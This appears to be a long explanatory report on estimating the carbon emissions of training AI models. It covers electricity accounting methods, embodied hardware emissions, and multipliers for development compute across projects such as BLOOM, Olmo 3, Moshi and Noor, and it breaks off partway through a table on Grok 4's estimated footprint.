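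Location-based and market-based figures can differ widely. For Google's data centre in Iowa, Patterson and colleagues gave 0.478 kg CO2e per kilowatt-hour gross and 0.080 net of the company's clean-energy purchases, a sixfold difference for the same electricity. Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family gives 11,390 tonnes CO2e location-based and zero market-based, because Meta matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. On market-based figures, training the whole Llama 3.1 family emitted less than training BLOOM, but this comparison isn't useful for understanding either run.

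#### Annual and hourly matching

A company can claim zero market-based emissions while fossil-fuel plants supply its data centres for much of the year. Current rules let it match its electricity use with certificates over a year, so certificates for surplus solar power generated at noon in June can cover computing on a December night. GHG Protocol describes a building in California that matches night-time electricity use with daytime certificates. The law firm Linklaters describes a German data centre that runs entirely on gas overnight but uses certificates from daytime solar power in Spain.

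Hourly matching would require clean generation in the same hour as the consumption. Deliverability, a related idea, would require that the power could plausibly reach the consumer's grid. Hourly data can also improve location-based figures, since an annual average does not show the difference in grid emissions between a windy night and a still evening.

#### Average and marginal factors

A grid average divides the emissions from a region's power stations among its consumers. A marginal factor measures how much emissions would change if demand changed. The two differ because nuclear, wind and solar plants mostly already run as much as they can, which leaves gas and coal plants to supply additional demand.

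In *One number per hour is not enough*, Shi and Yan (2026) estimated both the average emissions rate and the rate for additional load in PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, whose territory includes the data centres of northern Virginia. They ranked PJM's fossil-fuel generating units by running cost for every hour of 2025, added a data centre's load and recorded which units would respond. In January, the grid average was 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, while the rate for an additional 100-megawatt load was 0.65. In July, the figures were 0.36 and 0.69. Over the whole of January, the additional load would cause about 48,000 tonnes of emissions, of which the location-based method assigns the data centre about 26,000.

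The other 22,000 tonnes are still counted, mostly in other companies' reports. They raise the regional average, so every consumer on the grid declares a little more. Over the year, other consumers would report between 47 and 59 per cent of the emissions that the load caused.

If every consumer used marginal factors in its emissions inventory, the inventories would add up to more than the power stations emitted. Shi and Yan cite an earlier test-system study in which using marginal factors gave more than twice the actual total. An average factor is therefore suitable for dividing a grid's emissions among its users, and a marginal factor for estimating the emissions caused by a decision to train a model.

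A marginal factor can also be wrong for a very large load, because it describes the effect of a very small change in demand. In one modelled hour, on the morning of 20 January 2025, the next unit to respond burned coal and emitted 0.96 kg per kilowatt-hour. It had only 47.5 megawatts to spare, so a gas unit emitting 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour had to supply the rest of a 100-megawatt increase. Emissions from the whole increase averaged 0.66 kg per kilowatt-hour, which the marginal factor overstated by 45 per cent. For an increase of 1,000 megawatts, the marginal factor was off by more than 10 per cent in at least 60 per cent of hours in every month except July.

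These errors largely cancel over a month, so an average of marginal factors is probably adequate for a training run that lasts weeks at a steady load. A developer deciding which hour to start a large job needs a figure for that hour and that size of load. The model behind the PJM results ignores transmission congestion and imports. It also holds nuclear and renewable output fixed, so it covers how existing plants respond but not any wind farm or gas plant built because of the data centre.

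#### The dispute over contracts

Supporters of market-based figures argue that a company should get credit for the electricity it buys. A grid average would give a company that finances a new solar farm almost the same footprint as a neighbour that does nothing. Electricity from different plants mixes on the grid, and no meter can show which plant supplied a given server. Many respondents to GHG Protocol's consultation held that the market-based method is meant to reflect what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses. They also argued that simple rules keep more companies in the market for clean power.

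Critics reply that many purchases change little. Buying a certificate from a hydroelectric dam that has run for decades does not add clean generation, and *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* argues more broadly that certificates do not necessarily reduce marginal grid emissions. Some respondents to the consultation wanted companies to make clean-energy claims only for newer projects. The objection is much weaker when a plant exists only because of a long-term contract, but a reader who sees "0 tonnes" on a model card cannot tell which kind of purchase that figure relies on.

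The GHG Protocol has been revising its Scope 2 rules since 2022. Its proposal, open for comment from October 2025 to January 2026, would keep both the location-based and market-based methods. Under the market-based method, large organisations would have to match their contracts to their consumption hour by hour and buy power that could be delivered to them. Smaller organisations could continue to match annually, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment. Under the location-based method, companies would have to use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and credible.

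The GHG Protocol's plan for hourly matching drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and most opposed it. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22 per cent of respondents strongly favoured it, and only 12 per cent of businesses did. Opponents mainly feared that it would discourage clean energy purchases and create heavy administrative and auditing work, or thought it should be voluntary. Supporters said that it would make the accounts more accurate and direct money to new clean capacity, and that the registries and data it needs already exist in a growing number of markets.

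In July 2026 GHG Protocol's standards board responded by asking its technical group to develop several market-based approaches. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to merge its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization, hold another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the result in the last quarter of 2028. Until then, it advises companies that want to go further to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

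New requirements from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, may also make companies publish hourly figures sooner. Trellis reports that the initiative has made hourly matching optional for now. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that major energy users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. A company could therefore keep buying annual certificates, but it would have to show how much of its consumption they fail to cover.

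#### On-site gas

Some new data centres burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, so the grid's average carbon intensity describes only part of their supply. Xie and colleagues calculate that on-site gas raises the carbon intensity of electricity for AI data centres in Tennessee from the grid average of 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512. An estimate based on the grid average would be 36 per cent too low.

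Simple-cycle turbines make up most of the on-site generation planned for 2030 in the United States. Developers can install them quickly, but they waste more heat than combined-cycle plants. On-site plants are projected to supply 20 per cent of the electricity for US AI data centres by 2030. In Texas, on-site generation would cancel nearly all the benefit of a cleaner grid. The state's AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid did not change. Grid improvements alone would cut that to 10 million, but planned on-site generation would raise it to 16 million. These projections assume that developers carry out their announced plans and keep using the turbines routinely after connecting to the grid. They also omit emissions from producing and transporting the gas, such as methane leaks.

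A training figure that covers only Scope 2 can omit emissions from on-site generation, depending on who owns the turbines. If the reporting company owns or controls them, their emissions belong in Scope 1 and the figure leaves them out. If a contractor owns them, the company is buying the electricity, and the emissions belong in Scope 2. The physical emissions are the same in both cases, so an estimator comparing two sites should add the scopes together.

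### The hardware's share

Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. They mostly occur before a chip does any work, so an estimator has to spread them over its service life and charge each run for the hours it occupied:

embodied emissions of a run = GPU-hours × emissions per chip ÷ (service life in hours × share of time in use)

To estimate the emissions from manufacturing BLOOM's training hardware, Luccioni and colleagues assumed 150 kg of CO2e for each GPU and 2,500 kg for each eight-GPU server. That comes to 462.5 kg per GPU, including its share of the server. They also assumed that the hardware would last six years and be in use 85 per cent of the time, which gives 0.0104 kg per GPU-hour. BLOOM's training took 1.08 million GPU-hours, so its share of the manufacturing emissions was 11.2 tonnes.

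Morrison and colleagues used 0.013 kg per GPU-hour and a four-year life for Olmo 3, citing the BLOOM study among their sources. Spreading BLOOM's hardware estimate of 462.5 kg over four years of uninterrupted use gives 0.0132 kg per GPU-hour, so the Olmo 3 value seems to rest on that estimate with different assumptions about use. Olmo 3 ran on later chips than BLOOM. Morrison and colleagues call their embodied figures rough approximations and urge manufacturers to disclose their own.

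Manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour depend heavily on the assumed service life and idle time. With a three-year life and chips in use half the time, 462.5 kg becomes 0.035 kg per GPU-hour, 3.4 times BLOOM's rate for identical hardware. A short life is plausible for a company that replaces its chips with each new generation, and low use is plausible for a research cluster between projects. If a footprint counts only busy hours, the manufacturing emissions must also be divided by busy hours, or some of them will not be assigned to any job.

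This formula is awkward to apply to second-hand hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a language-model server built from discarded GPUs, gives two ways to count manufacturing emissions. The first spreads the full amount again over a second life of three, five or eight years, so adding it to the original owner's accounts would count the same emissions twice. The second counts none, because the emissions have already been attributed to the first owner's use.

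#### How large the share is

Published shares run from 4 per cent to more than 20, mostly because the electricity differs.

| | Embodied share of total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 22% (11.2 of 50.5 t) | Final training run, idle nodes and hardware |
| Olmo 3 | 4% (172 of 4,251 t) | Whole project before release |
| Mistral Large 2 | at most 14.5% | Training, 18 months of use, hardware and other stages |
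| Google TPUs | about 11% | Six years of service, location-based |

Manufacturing accounts for a high share of BLOOM's emissions because its electricity was very clean, at 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. With the same hardware on Olmo 3's supply, at 332 grams, BLOOM's operational emissions would have been about 229 tonnes instead of 39, and manufacturing would have made up less than 5 per cent of the total. A high manufacturing share can therefore be a sign of low total emissions.

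Mistral's life-cycle study of its Large 2 model attributes 85.5 per cent of the 20,400 tonnes to training and inference. The other 14.5 per cent includes servers, data-centre construction and users' devices, so it is an upper limit for hardware manufacture. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that the company does not make clear where research and development fit in.

The best evidence on chips comes from two recent life-cycle studies. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal data on five of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) chips and gave the first published figures for the manufacturing emissions of an AI accelerator. It also introduced compute carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of computation over the hardware's life. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) summarises the results as 38 to 114 grams of embodied emissions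 and 316 to 929 grams of location-based operational emissions per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The embodied figures include host processors, motherboards and the data-centre building.

Embodied emissions were therefore about 12 per cent of operational emissions for these chips, compared with 4 per cent for Olmo 3. Applying Google's ratio to Olmo 3 would raise its hardware emissions from 172 tonnes to nearly 500. The comparison is rough because the chips and grids differ, but Google had first-party manufacturing data and included the building, so the Olmo 3 figure is more likely too low than too high. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) adds about 16 per cent to operational emissions to account for GPU manufacture.

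For NVIDIA's A100, the chip that trained BLOOM, *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* cites a cradle-to-grave study that found emissions of 0.0054 kg per hour over three years. If that rate applies to every hour of the three years, the total is about 142 kg per chip, close to the 150 kg that Luccioni and colleagues had to assume. This figure covers only the chip. The rest of the server accounts for two-thirds of the embodied emissions in BLOOM's calculation, so two estimates that use the same chip figure could differ threefold if one omits the rest of the server.

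Under market-based accounting, if a company's electricity contracts cut its operational emissions sixfold, as in Iowa, the embodied share of emissions from Google's TPUs rises from about 11 to about 42 per cent. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that manufacturing emissions can exceed operational emissions when the power is very clean and the hardware is busy.

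The balance between electricity and manufacturing emissions also affects when to replace old chips. Keeping chips longer spreads their manufacturing emissions over more work, but Schneider and colleagues found that compute carbon intensity improved threefold from the TPU v4i to the newer v6e. Where electricity causes most of the emissions, replacing chips early with much more efficient ones may lower the total. On nearly carbon-free power, keeping them longer is usually better.

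### One gigawatt-hour at the chips

Suppose a training run uses 1 GWh (1,000 MWh), measured at the chips. On H100s drawing 649 watts each, the run takes about 1.54 million GPU-hours. The table converts this electricity into emissions under a narrow and a wide set of choices, using Olmo 3's overhead factors and the two carbon intensities for Google's Iowa site. The run is hypothetical because no single data centre had this combination of values.

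| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment counted | Accelerator chips only | All computing equipment, cooling and power distribution |
| Electricity | 1,000 MWh | 2,088 MWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.080 kg per kWh, net of contracts | 0.478 kg per kWh, gross |
| Emissions from electricity | 80 t | 998 t |
| Hardware manufacture | Excluded | 54 t (three-year life, in use half the time) |
| Total | 80 t | 1,052 t |

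The wide total is 13 times the narrow one. Carbon intensity accounts for a factor of 6.0, other computing equipment for 1.74, cooling and power distribution for 1.2, and hardware manufacture for 1.05. If the hardware lasted six years and were in use 85 per cent of the time, as assumed for BLOOM, its manufacture would add only 16 tonnes. Even the wide total excludes the electricity the chips draw when idle, as they are for half their life.

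The narrow total is incomplete because it omits the servers and cooling that the chips needed to run. The choice between gross and net carbon intensity, however, depends on the purpose. The gross value gives the physical intensity of the local supply, while the net value is the one needed to check a company's market-based inventory. Neither measures how much the run raised emissions. On PJM's grid in January 2025, the same 2,088 MWh would have come to about 730 tonnes at the average intensity and 1,360 at the marginal one, excluding hardware manufacture.

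If the developer publishes the carbon intensity with its 80 tonnes, a reader can divide the tonnes by the intensity to recover the 1,000 MWh, then recalculate with different choices. But if the developer buys enough certificates to cover the whole year, its market-based figure for electricity is zero, and the reader cannot recover the energy from it.

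## Compute spent before the final training run

Developers train many models that they never release. They compare designs and data mixtures on small models, tune settings and discard runs that fail. The R&D multiplier measures this work against the final run:

R&D multiplier = (final-run compute + development compute) ÷ final-run compute

Development compute includes experiments, tuning, failed runs and ablations, which are tests that remove one component to find out what it contributed. The multiplier is total compute (development plus the final run) divided by the final run's compute. It is 1 for a project with no development compute, 5 if the final run takes 20 per cent of the total, and 10 if it takes 10 per cent.

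Percentages for development compute are easy to misread. "Development was 50 per cent" can mean half of the total, which gives a multiplier of 2 on the final-run figure, or half as much as the final run, which gives a multiplier of 1.5.

In their study of the speech model Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues separate research from development. Research is open-ended experimentation with designs and training methods. Development is structured preparation for the final run, such as searching for the best hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) or training a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. In the formula, development compute includes both research and development. Research is harder to budget for than a tuning search because a team cannot know in advance how many designs will fail before one works.

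### From 4,789 jobs to a rule of thumb

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives an early count of the work done before a final training run. The count comes from the training logs of LISA, a model that labels the grammar of sentences, which Strubell had published with other colleagues the year before. Over 172 days, the project ran 4,789 training jobs in 123 grid searches, each of which tried out combinations of settings. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days.

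The project's 4,789 jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, and training a single LISA model took 120, so the whole project used about 2,000 times the compute of one training run. Counting jobs instead of hours would have given a multiplier of 4,789, more than twice as high, because the average job was much shorter than a full training run. One run emitted about 18 kilograms of CO2e, and the whole project emitted about 36 tonnes.

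A multiplier of 2,000 is possible only when a single run takes little compute. At that ratio, the experiments behind GPT-3 would have kept its 10,000 chips busy for about 80 years. Patterson and colleagues argued in 2021 that because a large language model can take a month to train, its developers cannot practically repeat the full run many times and probably explore on smaller tasks. They suggested that practitioners study whole projects and work out rules of thumb for estimating the total footprint from the final run. Their only evidence for such a ratio was a project in automated model design whose exploration used about as much compute as its final training, a multiplier of about 2. They also warned that outsiders could not verify what a paper said about its preliminary work.

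Meta's developers reached a similar figure for OPT, a language model about the size of GPT-3. *BLOOM* (2022), the technical paper on the BLOOM model, reports their estimate that experiments, baselines and ablations brought OPT's total footprint to roughly twice that of the final run.

### Shares of different totals

The BLOOM paper says that the final run produced about 37 per cent of the "overall emissions" of the research workshop behind the model. That total covers only dynamic emissions, which exclude idle servers and hardware manufacture. In the journal version of *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) attribute 24.69 of the 66.29 tonnes to the final run.

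BLOOM's final training run used 1.08 million of the project's 3.46 million GPU-hours, or 31 per cent. Its share of dynamic energy and emissions was larger because the project spent 2.2 million GPU-hours on older V100 chips, which have a lower power rating than the A100s that trained the final model. The multiplier from BLOOM's final run to the whole project is therefore 3.2 in GPU-hours and 2.7 in dynamic energy or emissions.

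The journal paper also gives a total of 123.82 tonnes that includes idle electricity and hardware manufacture. The final run's 50.5 tonnes are 41 per cent of it. This total seems to contain an addition error. It is exactly 50.5 plus 73.32, and 73.32 is close to the whole workshop's emissions from idle electricity and manufacture. If so, the sum counts those two items twice for the final run and leaves out the dynamic emissions of all the other runs. Adding the workshop's 66.3 tonnes of dynamic emissions, 35.9 tonnes for manufacture and about 39 tonnes for idle electricity (estimated using the final run's ratio) gives about 141 tonnes. The final run's share of that is 36 per cent, close to its 37 per cent share of dynamic emissions alone.

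Most of the other compute went into training smaller models. A 104-billion-parameter model accounted for 23 per cent of the dynamic emissions, 1-billion-parameter models for 14 per cent and evaluation for less than 4 per cent. The workshop also released some of these smaller models, so some of the apparent development compute produced usable results. If all the 1-billion-parameter work counted as final training, BLOOM's multiplier would fall from 2.7 to about 2.0. Including work done on other clusters would raise the multiplier, since the accounts cover only the part of the project that ran on the cluster used for the final training, as López-Rauhut and colleagues point out.

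The most common misreading involves figures for the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, covered models from 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. They logged the power of one server throughout each run and multiplied it by the number of servers in use. The 813 development runs emitted 159 tonnes and the final runs 312 tonnes. Development emissions were therefore about half those of final training, or a third of the combined total, which gives an emissions multiplier of 1.5.

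Later papers misreported this as half of the total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites the study as evidence that development runs can make up at least half of the total footprint. Even the Olmo 3 paper, which shares the study's lead author, describes the earlier result as about 50 per cent of total compute. An estimator who relied on these descriptions would use a multiplier of 2 and get 624 tonnes, whereas the project's own accounts give 471 tonnes, excluding hardware.

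Development took 680,000 of a stated 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 per cent, which would make the multiplier from final runs to total 1.7. The stated total probably leaves out some final-run hours, because dividing the final runs' energy by the remaining 970,000 hours gives about 940 watts per chip, including cooling, while an H100 at full power in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 would need only 840.

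The line between final and development runs is unclear here too, because the "final" list includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development runs raises the energy multiplier from 1.50 to 1.66.

### One project, several multipliers

Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours on the training cluster for Olmo 3, and development used 82.2 per cent of them. They publish enough detail to calculate the multiplier in several ways.

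| What is compared | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, without synthetic data | 8.34 million ÷ 1.49 million | 5.6 |
| Emissions, without synthetic data or hardware | (647 + 2,757) t ÷ 647 t | 5.3 |
| All emissions over final-run emissions | 4,251 t ÷ 647 t | 6.6 |

The first two values differ because development used less electricity per GPU-hour. A constant overhead factor for servers or cooling cancels out because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The 6.6 is useful for quickly converting a published final-run figure to a project total, but it reflects more than experimentation. It includes 675 tonnes for synthetic data, and it counts hardware manufacture for the whole project in the numerator but none in the denominator. Adding the final runs' share of the hardware, about 19 tonnes, to the denominator lowers the ratio to 6.4.

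Synthetic data is the hardest item to classify as either development or final training. Olmo 3's developers used other models to write training examples and filter out questions that were too easy, and the final runs depended on this data. If data generation counts as final training, the emissions multiplier falls to 3.1. If it counts as development and the estimator adds up GPU-hours across all makes of chip, the multiplier rises to 8.9, because the AMD machines ran for 4.9 million hours at low power. Morrison and colleagues keep those hours separate for this reason. The multiplier for Olmo 3 can therefore range from 3.1 to 8.9, depending on the unit and on where development is taken to end.

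The choice of unit matters even more for Noor, a project to build Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) attribute only 4 per cent of the project's 36.5 tonnes of emissions to small-scale research and development, less than to data storage (12 per cent) or flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi (18 per cent). That 4 per cent includes processing the training text, and the experiments alone emitted 0.65 tonnes, under 2 per cent of the total.

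This makes Noor look like a counterexample to every other project, but most of the effect comes from the electricity. The team ran its experiments in Luxembourg, at 60 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and most of its main training in the United Arab Emirates, at 600 grams. Comparing only the experiments with the main training gives these multipliers:

- 1.28 in GPU-hours (16,800 for experiments and about 60,100 for main training)
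- 1.26 in energy (10.7 and 41.6 MWh)
- 1.03 in emissions (0.65 and 23.8 tonnes)

Someone who applied the emissions value to a project on a single grid would almost eliminate its development footprint.

Noor's multiplier is the lowest of any project with published accounts, even in GPU-hours, and also the least certain. Noor was still under way in 2022, so its experiments may not have been complete. Lakim and colleagues calculated the main training hours from model size, token count and an assumed chip speed, which leaves out crashes and restarts. They also expected research and development to grow roughly in line with model size, because numerical problems in a larger model take more resources to track down.

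### Where the development compute goes

Olmo 3's multiplier varies widely between training stages. In the table, supervised fine-tuning means training on example answers, and preference optimisation means training on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
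| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | 39.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | 14.1 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% | 12.3 |
| All stages | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Every stage after pretraining has a development share above 91 per cent, but a small stage can have a high share and still use little development compute. Pretraining has the lowest share but the most development hours, at 2.8 million. Together, pretraining, mid-training and data mixing account for 76 per cent of all development compute, and the three post-training stages account for the other 24 per cent.

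Reasoning models need more post-training than ordinary ones. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training specific to the reasoning variant used 98,464 kWh, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for the instruction-following variant. Reinforcement learning caused nearly all of the difference. The reasoning model has to generate long attempts at each problem, averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and this took 87 per cent of the energy in this phase.

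The factor of 17 applies only to post-training. Both variants start from the same base, which took 1.5 million kWh, so the finished reasoning model took only 6 per cent more energy than the finished instruction model. At 7 billion parameters, the post-training ratio was just 1.8. Reasoning has a larger effect during development, when reinforcement-learning experiments across all variants took about 1.3 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as all of Olmo 3's final runs combined.

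Moshi provides a closer look at the individual runs. It is a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations in real time, and Kyutai built it over nine months. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues logs of 3,534 training runs, along with overall totals for Helium, the text model on which Moshi builds. The project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, and training the final models took less than 4 per cent of them, so the multiplier is above 25. The rest of the compute divides as follows:

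- Designing models and tuning hyperparameters took 71 per cent.
- Ablations and safety analyses took 11 per cent.
- Failed runs took 10 per cent.
- Debugging took 3.9 per cent, about as much as the final training.

The researchers ran most of the ablations after training the final model, because they needed them for the published paper. An estimate that stops when the final run ends would therefore omit about three times the compute used in that run.

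The number of runs is a poor guide to how much compute they used. In the logs, 13 per cent of runs account for 89 per cent of the compute, and the 19 largest, each of more than three GPU-years, account for 30 per cent. Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs as failures, 42 per cent of the total, but usually stopped them early. Only four of them used more than one GPU-year, compared with 13 of the 80 ablation runs. An estimate based on incomplete records could therefore omit thousands of short jobs with little effect, but omitting a few dozen long ones would make it far too low.

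Kyutai had no power readings for past runs, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed the same power draw for all of them. Moshi's multiplier is therefore the same whether measured in energy or GPU-hours. If debugging and early experiments drew less power than the final runs, as development did for Olmo 3, the true energy multiplier would be somewhat lower.

### Why the multipliers differ

The table puts the projects in order of the size of their final runs. The emissions column excludes hardware manufacture and synthetic data.

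| Project | Final-run GPU-hours | Multiplier in GPU-hours | Multiplier in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 120 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Noor | 60,100 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| Moshi | under 130,000 | over 25 | over 25 |
| Earlier OLMo series | about 970,000 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | 1.08 million | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.49 million | 5.6 | 5.3 |

#### Novelty

López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that new kinds of model need more experimentation. Years of published work on language models let developers test ideas on small versions and predict the results at full size. Speech-to-speech models have no comparable literature, so more of the experiments have to be large. The Moshi project provides some of the best evidence for this because one laboratory, Kyutai, built all the parts. The multiplier was about 6.5 for Helium, a fairly standard language model, and about 40 for the main speech model. Kyutai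 also built a variant of the main model to generate speech for training data. Because the design already existed, the multipliers for the variant's two training phases were only about 9 and 12.

Moshi's tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens and back, does not fit this explanation. López-Rauhut and colleagues class it among the more standard components, yet its final run took only 0.9 per cent of its compute, a multiplier of about 110. This may be because the final run was small. Researchers can repeat a small run many times, as with LISA, and any fixed amount of experimentation produces a higher multiplier when the final run is small. Helium's final run made up 57 per cent of all final training in the project, which would lower its multiplier. Some of the gap between 6.5 and 40 may therefore reflect the size of the final runs rather than novelty.

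The size of the final run isn't enough on its own to estimate the multiplier. The earlier OLMo series, BLOOM and Olmo 3 each used between about 1 and 1.5 million GPU-hours on final runs, but their multipliers differ by more than a factor of three.

#### Number of stages

Morrison and colleagues argue that Olmo 3 has a higher multiplier than the earlier OLMo series because its training process was longer. In their account, a project that only pretrains a model has one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. Their figures for each stage only partly support this explanation. Without post-training, Olmo 3's multiplier in GPU-hours would still be 4.9, compared with at most 1.7 for the earlier series, whose experiments also covered pretraining and mid-training. Including all the post-training stages raises it only to 5.6.

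Most of the increase therefore came from more experimentation in the early stages, especially with data mixtures. The number of final models also affects the multiplier, since training more of them from the same experiments lowers it. The earlier accounts cover 813 development runs and 13 final models, including unreleased ones, whereas the Olmo 3 experiments led to two base models.

#### A new laboratory

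Moshi was Kyutai's first large project, and the researchers built everything from scratch. The logs don't support the extra mistakes a new team might make as the main reason for Moshi's high multiplier. If the final runs used exactly 4 per cent of the compute, removing every failed and debugging run would lower the multiplier from 25 to about 21.5.

López-Rauhut and colleagues argue instead that established laboratories reuse code, data and knowledge from earlier projects, and that their accounts of a new project leave out the compute used to produce them. Kyutai had no earlier projects, so its accounts include nearly everything. This is plausible, but more experience does not reliably mean a lower multiplier. The Allen Institute's multiplier rose with Olmo 3, although it had already built several generations of OLMo. BLOOM, which came from a one-year workshop of more than a thousand researchers,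 has a much lower multiplier than Moshi.

#### Completeness of the logs

Fuller records raise the multiplier because they include work that other accounts miss. If Moshi's accounts left out failed runs, debugging, ablations and safety analyses, its multiplier would fall from 25 to about 19. If they also left out early exploration, which took 25 per cent of the compute, it would fall to roughly 12, assuming that the categories do not overlap. Incomplete records elsewhere could therefore explain up to about half of Moshi's multiplier, but not why the reduced figure is still more than twice Olmo 3's.

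Six projects that differ in so many ways are too few to separate these causes. For conventional language models, the recorded multipliers range from 1.3 to 6.5 in GPU-hours. The most recent full account, Olmo 3, is near the top of that range, and its development share of 82 per cent agrees with spending-based estimates for large AI companies. Noor's 1.3 comes from a small project that followed an established type of model. Moshi's 40 shows how high the multiplier can be for a new kind of model, but it is a poor default for the next version of an existing one.

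### Experiments that serve later models

The main objection to the multiplier is that it attributes to one release the emissions from research that benefits many. Patterson and colleagues compare an architecture search to running supercomputer simulations to design an efficient light bulb, and training a model to manufacturing a bulb. Nobody would add the emissions of the whole simulation to every bulb. As an example of reuse, they report that developers had copied the public code for one family of image models designed by architecture search more than 4,000 times.

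Other preparatory work can also serve more than one project. Lakim and colleagues processed web text for the Arabic language model Noor in every language their software supported, not just Arabic, and note that later projects could share the emissions. BLOOM's smaller models remained in use after the workshop ended. Published ablations can save other teams from repeating the experiments.

The objection is sound about how to divide emissions between models, but it does not reduce the total. Emissions left out of one release's accounts have to be counted in another's. In practice they are usually counted in none, because later reports also cover only final runs. The light-bulb comparison also depends on the number of units produced. A factory may make millions of bulbs from one design, so each bulb's share of the simulation is tiny, whereas the Olmo 3 experiments led directly to two base models.

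Models also inherit research as well as passing it on. If a laboratory does the same amount of development for each generation and half of it always benefits the next, every model gives away as much as it receives, and the multiplier stays the same. The multiplier changes when development is growing. Suppose that half of the earlier OLMo development benefited Olmo 3, and that half of Olmo 3's will benefit its successor:

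- Half of Olmo 3's own development is about 1,379 tonnes.
- The earlier series emitted 159 tonnes in development at the chips and cooling, or about 277 with Olmo 3's allowance for other server equipment. Half of that is about 138 tonnes.
- Adding both to the final runs' 647 tonnes gives 2,164 tonnes, a multiplier of 3.3 instead of 5.3.

The figure of one-half is invented, because no laboratory has published how much of its research it reuses. The example still shows that sharing can considerably lower the multiplier of a fast-growing project, though it leaves another 1,379 tonnes to be attributed to the next model.

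Distinguishing research from development helps in choosing a more realistic share of emissions to assign to a release. Open-ended research into a new training method may benefit a laboratory for years, and other laboratories too if it publishes the results. Development work, such as a search for the best learning rate for one model on one data mixture, is much less useful to anyone else, so most of its emissions belong to that model's release.

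Which multiplier to use also depends on the decision. López-Rauhut and colleagues define the product of their assessment as the development and public release of a speech model with Moshi's abilities, so all of the project's compute counts toward Moshi. A company deciding whether to start a similar project from scratch should use the full multiplier, because it would have to do most of that work itself. A team training another copy of Olmo 3 from the published recipe would repeat little of the research, so its multiplier is close to 1. A laboratory's annual footprint counts each of that year's runs once, so the compute doesn't need to be divided between models.

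## Estimating training at companies that disclose little

The companies that train the largest models rarely publish GPU-hours, energy readings or development logs. Outsiders can still estimate a final training run from its FLOP count or from the size, power and running time of the cluster. They can also estimate a company's research computing from its spending, as Denain and Wu did in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Dividing research spending by the cost of the final runs gives an R&D multiplier in money. Applying that multiplier to carbon requires several more assumptions, some of them doubtful.

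### Estimating the final run

Estimating training energy from FLOP requires guessing the chips' utilisation. Estimating it from the number of chips and their running time avoids that guess, but those figures usually come from leaks, press reports or satellite images. Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* cites an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 based on leaked specifications of 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. That gives 51 to 62 GWh, or about 12,500 to 15,000 tonnes at the average carbon intensity of California's grid.

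Stanford's estimate for GPT-4 is 5,184 tonnes. Masley attributes the gap between the two estimates largely to different carbon intensities, but that cannot fully explain it. For 51 GWh to emit only 5,184 tonnes, the electricity would need a carbon intensity of 0.10 kg per kilowatt-hour, slightly lower than that of the cleanest regional grid in the United States. The two energy estimates probably differ as well.

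#### Grok 4, assumption by assumption

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh and emitted 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This is one of the few estimates for a recent frontier model with every step published. The table shows the basis for each input, another defensible value, and how using that value would change the emissions estimate if the other inputs stayed the same.

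| Input | Epoch AI's value | Basis | Another defensible value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 246 million | Details of Grok 3's training, plus an assumed increase for Grok 4 | 343 million, from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Olmo 3's 41% utilisation | +39% |
| Average power per chip | 525 W | Assumed version of the H100 (700 W), at a typical 75% of peak draw | 649 W, measured on Olmo 3 | +24% |
| Other computing equipment | × 2.03 | General assumption | × 1.74, used for Olmo 3 | −14% |
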